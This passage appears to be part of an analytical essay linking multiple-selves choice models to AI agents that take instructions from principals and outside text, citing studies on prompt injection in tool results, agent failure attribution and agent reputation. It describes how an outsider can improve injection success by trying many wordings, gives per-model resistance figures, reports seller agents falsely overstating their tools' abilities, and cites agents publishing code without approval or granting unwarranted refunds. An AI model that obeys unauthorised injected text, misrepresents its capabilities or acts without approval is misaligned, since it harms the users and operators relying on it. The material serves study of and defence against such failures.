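Of the model's predictions, compromise applies least well to instructions. Hot and Cold end up with a mixture because goods are divisible and Ego values satisfying both. If one instruction specifies two-space indentation and another specifies four, three spaces satisfies neither. An agent may still find a sensible middle course, such as preparing the invoice fix tonight and leaving it ready for approval, but it does so by working out what the people want, not by balancing how well each text is satisfied.

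Predictions about gains from trade also fail. Economists can ask whether two selves have missed a bargain that would benefit both, as the planner and the doer do when they fight instead of drawing lots. Instructions have no payoffs, so only the company and the programmer can miss such a bargain. They would miss one if, for example, the programmer would gladly have accepted a morning release in exchange for a quick review. But finding that bargain requires information about both parties that their instructions may not contain.

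Instructions also have no welfare, unlike the selves in a multiple-selves model. Gul and Pesendorfer note that in Strotz's theory, taking away an option is a clear improvement only if it makes every self better off. In their own model, a person has one consistent set of preferences and is plainly better off without the hamburger on the menu. Neither standard applies when a developer deletes a line from a repository file, because the line can't be made better or worse off. Whether the deletion is an improvement depends on the people who use the software.

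Predictions that use only the order or prominence of instructions can still apply to AI agents. A strict ranking may forecast which instruction prevails, and a more noticeable instruction may prevail more often, though this has to be measured on the model in question. The advice to remove temptations also carries over, but only because the agent might give in, which is Bénabou and Pycia's reason. If a coding agent publishes without approval in one job out of ten, taking away its publishing tool prevents those failures. Taking the tool away from an agent that already waits for approval every time does not spare it any effort of self-control.

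## Sources chosen by outside parties

A theorist who explains someone's choices with three selves can expect the same three selves to be there the next day. But an AI agent may encounter a new instruction source each time it opens a web page, a file or an email, and its principals choose only some of what it reads. This matters because a multiple-selves model typically has no testable implications unless something limits the number of selves, even when the theorist knows exactly how their preferences combine, as Ambrus and Rozen (2015) show in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*.

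Kalai and colleagues had already found that enough rankings can explain any pattern of choice when the observer knows nothing about how the rankings combine. Even a known aggregation rule typically excludes some patterns only if the number of selves is fixed.

### Five selves for every mistake

Ambrus and Rozen measure irrationality by counting mistakes. Write *c*(A) for what a person chooses from menu A. Then A contains a mistake if there is a larger menu B that includes everything on A, and

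c(B) is on A, but c(A) ≠ c(B).

The diner who orders chicken over steak, but steak when the menu also has frog's legs, makes one mistake, on the two-dish menu. Ambrus and Rozen's count adds a condition on the size of the menu. The number of mistakes that a model is guaranteed to explain grows linearly with the number of selves. The working-paper version, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models*, shows that in all but exceptional cases a theorist needs at most five "reasons" for every "mistake". This assumes, roughly, that multiplying every self's utilities by the same number leaves the choice unchanged.

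Rosenfeld and colleagues adapted the proof for machine learning. In their account, some of the extra selves isolate the menus on which mistakes occur, and the model then handles each isolated group of menus separately. With ℓ selves, it can handle up to (ℓ − 1)/5 groups, so one group needs six selves and two groups need eleven.

The total can become very large. Ten options form 1,013 menus with at least two items. The full menu cannot contain a mistake, because no menu is larger, and neither can the nine-item menu that lacks the option chosen from the full one. That leaves at most 1,011 mistakes, so at five selves each the limit is 5,055. Kalai and colleagues' observer, who can assign any ranking to any menu, never needs more than nine. Under a fixed rule, a strange pattern therefore takes more selves to explain, but it can still be explained. Five selves per mistake is also an upper limit,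 and some mistakes need far fewer. Suppose the coding agent's choices among three testing plans run in a circle, and it takes plan *a* when all three are available. That record contains one mistake, and three sources were enough to produce the circle under majority rule.

A limit on the number of selves brings predictions back. Green and Hojman (2015), in *Monotonic Aggregation of Preferences and the Rationalization of Choice Functions*, study rules under which an option that wins still wins after some of the selves move it up their rankings. Almost any such rule can produce any pattern of choice if the theorist may use whatever preferences and weights are convenient. But with only two preferences over three options, these rules can produce the compromise effect and cannot produce a cycle. On this theory, an agent that reads only the company's and the programmer's full rankings of the three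 plans should never choose in circles. It might start once the colleagues' file supplies a third ranking. (Manzini and Mariotti's commuter managed a cycle with two criteria, but one of those left some routes unranked.)

Bhardwaj and LiCalzi make the test stricter by specifying which of two selves is in charge. If one self chooses from small menus and the other from larger ones, control can change only once as the menu grows. This rules out a diner who chooses chicken over steak, switches to steak when fish is added, and goes back to chicken when frog's legs are added too, because control would have to change twice.

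### Sources that an experimenter can remove

Ambrus and Rozen conclude that researchers need reliable information on the number of selves. An AI agent's instruction sources are easy to count, but only after the job. The coding agent starts the invoice job with a system prompt, a repository file, a saved note and a user message, then searches the web, which can add more sources. A developer who tested it with five sources cannot know whether tomorrow's job will involve six or twenty. Any limit on the number is a guess, because the number depends on what strangers write and what the search returns.

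In the laboratory, however, the agent is a much better subject than a person. Nobody can remove the doer from a dieter and repeat the same lunch, but an agent can repeat a job without one of its sources and remember nothing of the first attempt. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, gives the general formula. The contribution of an event *e* to a run τ is

ΔU(e) = U(τ) − U(τ without e),

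where *U* measures how well the run turned out. If the invoice job succeeds 90 percent of the time with the note and 60 percent without it, the note contributes 30 points.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, turns this into a tool for finding why an agent failed. The tool goes back to one step, changes something, and reruns the agent from there many times, because a single rerun might differ by chance. A developer can have the model make the same decision again, force a different action, replace a tool result, edit the history or swap in another model. Asking a language model to read the transcript and identify the step that caused the failure works badly. The best accuracy on one benchmark Shah cites was about 14 percent.

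Removing sources one at a time can still mislead. Suppose the agent publishes without approval only when it has read both a web page that urges quick releases and a note that calls approvals slow. Removing either text prevents the failure, so each appears wholly responsible. If either text would have been enough, removing one changes nothing, so neither appears to have contributed. Shah addresses this with the Shapley value, which averages a step's effect over every combination of the other steps. In a simulated failure that needed two steps out of three, the method assigned those two 0.44 and 0.45 and the third almost zero. The total was 0.909, against a correct value of 0.91.

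Shah validated the method on simulated cases with known answers, and it does not cover real tools with side effects. Once an agent has published the invoices, it cannot rerun the job under the original conditions. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) avoids rerunning the job by revealing the agent's history to the model piece by piece and measuring how much each piece raises the likelihood of the action. In the paper's example, an agent grants an unreasonable refund because a stored memory records that a customer once responded well to one.

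Researchers can use methods like these to work out which sources mattered in a finished job, without a theory of selves. The results apply to a later job only if its text resembles that of the finished one.

### Text that authors choose because it works

Suppose the developer tests the coding agent on ordinary web pages that happen to contain directions, and the page prevails over the programmer in 10 percent of conflicts. That figure is a source strength for ordinary pages. Now suppose an outsider wants a particular result, writes ten different wordings and tries each of them. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of prevailing, the chance that at least one does is

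1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

With 22 wordings, the chance of at least one success passes 90 percent. Even if each wording had only a 1 percent chance, 100 wordings would give the outsider a 63 percent chance of at least one success.

How much the outsider gains depends on where the 10 percent comes from. If every wording works one time in ten, because the model picks its words partly at random, then a wording that succeeded once was lucky and will work in only 10 percent of later jobs. If one wording in ten works every time and the rest never do, an outsider who finds a working one can succeed in every later job. In that case, the developer's 10 percent is an average that includes the failing wordings, which a determined outsider would not use.

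The assumption of independence probably overstates the outsider's chances. A model that resists one wording is likely to resist close variations of it, so ten versions of one idea may be little more likely to succeed than one. The outsider also has to learn which text worked, and many people who post advice online never find out.

Selection of this kind doesn't require an attacker. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built two small markets from real data tools, one for Amazon and one for Instagram, with ten tools in each. They ran every tool on thirty products or accounts and checked for twelve kinds of information, so they knew which of 360 questions each tool could answer. Two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, acted as buyers and chose a tool for each question from short descriptions in random order. Other AI agents acted as sellers, whose only instruction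 was to get chosen more often, and could rewrite those descriptions after every round. Each seller saw a sample of its own tool's output, all the current descriptions and how many times buyers had chosen each tool.

Sellers running on all five models the researchers tried began to claim more for their tools, including that they returned information they usually failed to return. Buyers still found capable tools with four of the models, but with the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers copied the wording of popular rivals until the descriptions were nearly interchangeable.

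| Share of questions answered | Amazon | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer always picks a tool that can answer, if there is one | 98% | 94% |
| Vendors' original descriptions | 89% | 77% |
| Descriptions rewritten by Gemini 3.8 Flash sellers | about 30% | 40% |
| Buyer picks at random | 28% | 35% |

This damage occurred without new entrants, since the market had ten sellers throughout, and without any change in the buyers' models. A description saying that a tool returned prices had been decent evidence that it did, until sellers began choosing their claims by what sold. Anyone who measured the influence of descriptions in the first round and relied on that figure later would have misjudged how well descriptions guided buyers. Once the descriptions no longer differed in useful ways, buyers relied on a tool's place in the list, and tools that could answer almost nothing won between a quarter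 and two fifths of the choices.

Buyers in a real shop would also see prices, brand names and sales figures, which Tang and colleagues hid to isolate the effect of the text. The large gap between Gemini 3.8 Flash and the other four seller models suggests that the damage depends heavily on which model writes the text.

### Conflicts inside tool results

A tool description can only attract an agent's choice, but text inside a tool result can also give the agent directions that conflict with the user's. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 1,824 conflicts of this kind and 499 conflicts between a system prompt and a user. On average, the models upheld the system prompt against the user 84.6 percent of the time, but upheld the user's request against a tool result only 69.6 percent of the time. They passed more than 96 percent of comparable tasks without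 a conflict, so inability to do the tasks does not explain most of the failures.

The average combines very different rates for different kinds of instruction. Models followed instructions in tool results to withhold confidential information 80.3 percent of the time, but followed those about format, such as the language of the answer, only 49.8 percent. No single source strength for tool results would fit both figures.

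McCauley and colleagues also presented the conflicting text in four ways. In this table, the middle column shows the percentage of cases in which the model upheld the user's request, averaged over all four. The last column shows the percentage for the presentation in which the model did so least often.

| Model | Average of four presentations | Least resisted presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
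| GPT-5.4 | 97.2 | 95.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.6 | 86.7 |
| GLM 5 | 71.9 | 66.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 61.2 | 50.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 57.2 | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 33.7 | 19.6 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 32.6 | 12.4 |

An outsider who could test all four presentations would get the result in the last column, so the average overstates the safety of most of these models. The difference is small for the best of them and large for the weakest. An outsider who doesn't know which model will read a page has to guess which presentation to use, because the least resisted one varies by model. Grok 4.20, for example, did worst on the presentation that the 32 configurations resisted best on average.

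Developers can warn a model in the system prompt about trusting tool results, but the effect is just as uneven. With the mildest guidance, Grok 4.20 upheld the user's request 31.0 percent of the time and Nova 2 Lite 31.6 percent. With the strongest, Grok's rate rose to 88.9 percent and Nova's to 35.2 percent.

The researchers fixed all these texts in advance, and nobody revised them after seeing a model respond. Even the last column may therefore be too favourable for situations where whoever writes the text can keep trying. *IH-Challenge* measures that situation better, because its paid testers revised their attempts until they succeeded or gave up.

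A tool result can have authority if a principal has granted it. For example, a company may tell its agent to obey an authenticated permission checker before acting on any user's request. McCauley and colleagues distinguish this from a document that only purports to contain an authoritative decision and so has no authority. The measurements show how often models still obey text that no principal has authorised.

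### Advertisers and other cues

Outsiders influence people too. A bakery that lets the smell of bread into the street may tempt a dieter inside, and Bénabou and Pycia's salience term represents such a cue. Green and Hojman let each motive's weight depend on the available options, so a shop can shift the weights by changing what it displays. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi mention that the framing of a choice may determine which self makes it. In all these cases, the outsider changes how much influence a self has but not the set of selves.

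The as-if view's remaining prediction is that inconsistency vanishes where the sources agree. If all of a person's selves rank soup above a stale sandwich, an advertisement that changes only the selves' weights can't make the person choose the sandwich. A web page can do more to an AI agent, because it can add a ranking unlike any of the others. None of the coding agent's principals wants the settings file deleted, so the agent keeps it under any weighting of their instructions, but the stranger's page ranks deletion first. For an agent with web access, agreement among the principals is therefore not enough to rule out inconsistency.

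This contrast has limits. Advertising sometimes creates a wish for a product that the buyer had never heard of, and a theorist could count that wish as a new self. Conversely, a supporter of the one-system view could say that a web page adds no self because it is a cue that sets off the model's trained tendency to follow directions. But a new human wish still has to survive among the old ones. Ainslie's *A Selectionist View of the Ego* describes the ego as emerging from an "internal marketplace" of a person's interests, much as prices emerge from trade without anyone setting them. A slogan has to appeal to one of those interests before it changes what the person does, whereas a line on a web page needs only a model that follows it and may work the first time the model reads it.

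### Reputation when the parts can change

Buyers who can't trust a seller's description usually look at the seller's reputation. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, doubt that reputation works this way for AI agents. They list eight conditions a reputation system needs. For example, the same party has to persist from one transaction to the next, its past behaviour has to predict its future behaviour, a bad rating has to harm the party that receives it, and a new identity has to be hard to get.

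An agent's operator can replace its model, system prompt, tools or memory while keeping its name and ratings. The paper's title refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has two or more distinct personality states and gaps in memory between them. Courts have never settled whether to hold the whole person responsible or each state separately. Hu and colleagues think agents pose a harder problem, since a patient's states at least share a body.

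Replacing an agent's model makes its past record weaker evidence. Suppose the coding agent has finished 1,000 jobs without publishing unapproved code. If nothing about the agent or its work has changed, a customer can be 95 percent confident that it publishes unapproved code in fewer than about 0.3 percent of jobs. If the seller switched to another model after job 900, the record looks the same to the customer, but only the last 100 jobs are evidence about the present agent, and the limit rises to about 3 percent. If outsiders have meanwhile learned which wordings the agent follows, even those 100 jobs may be a poor guide, because the pages the agent read then were less likely to contain such wordings.

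Hu and colleagues propose tying an agent's identity cryptographically to its configuration, so that any change to the model, prompt, tools or memory would trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation. They concede that nobody has settled how large a change must be to count. Text from outsiders makes that question harder. If each new web page in the context counts as a change, the reputation resets many times in a single job and never builds up. If web pages don't count, the agent keeps its reputation through the one change that its operator doesn't control. Hu and colleagues would therefore also monitor agents as they work and stop those that depart from their declared behaviour, which doesn't require knowing what caused the departure.

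Hu and colleagues base their case on theory and on other researchers' experiments, and it is weaker for companies than for agents. They acknowledge that corporations also have reputations without bodies, but answer that real people stand behind a corporation, such as shareholders who lose money and executives who may face prosecution. Such people also stand behind the company that sells the coding agent. Hu and colleagues accept that holding the operator accountable works for today's services, where somebody can identify the operator. They expect it to fail as agents hand work to other agents or run without an owner. Until then, the programmer has better reason to rely on the seller's reputation than on the agent's. The seller is still there after it replaces the model, and it decides whether an agent with permission to publish may also read strangers' web pages.
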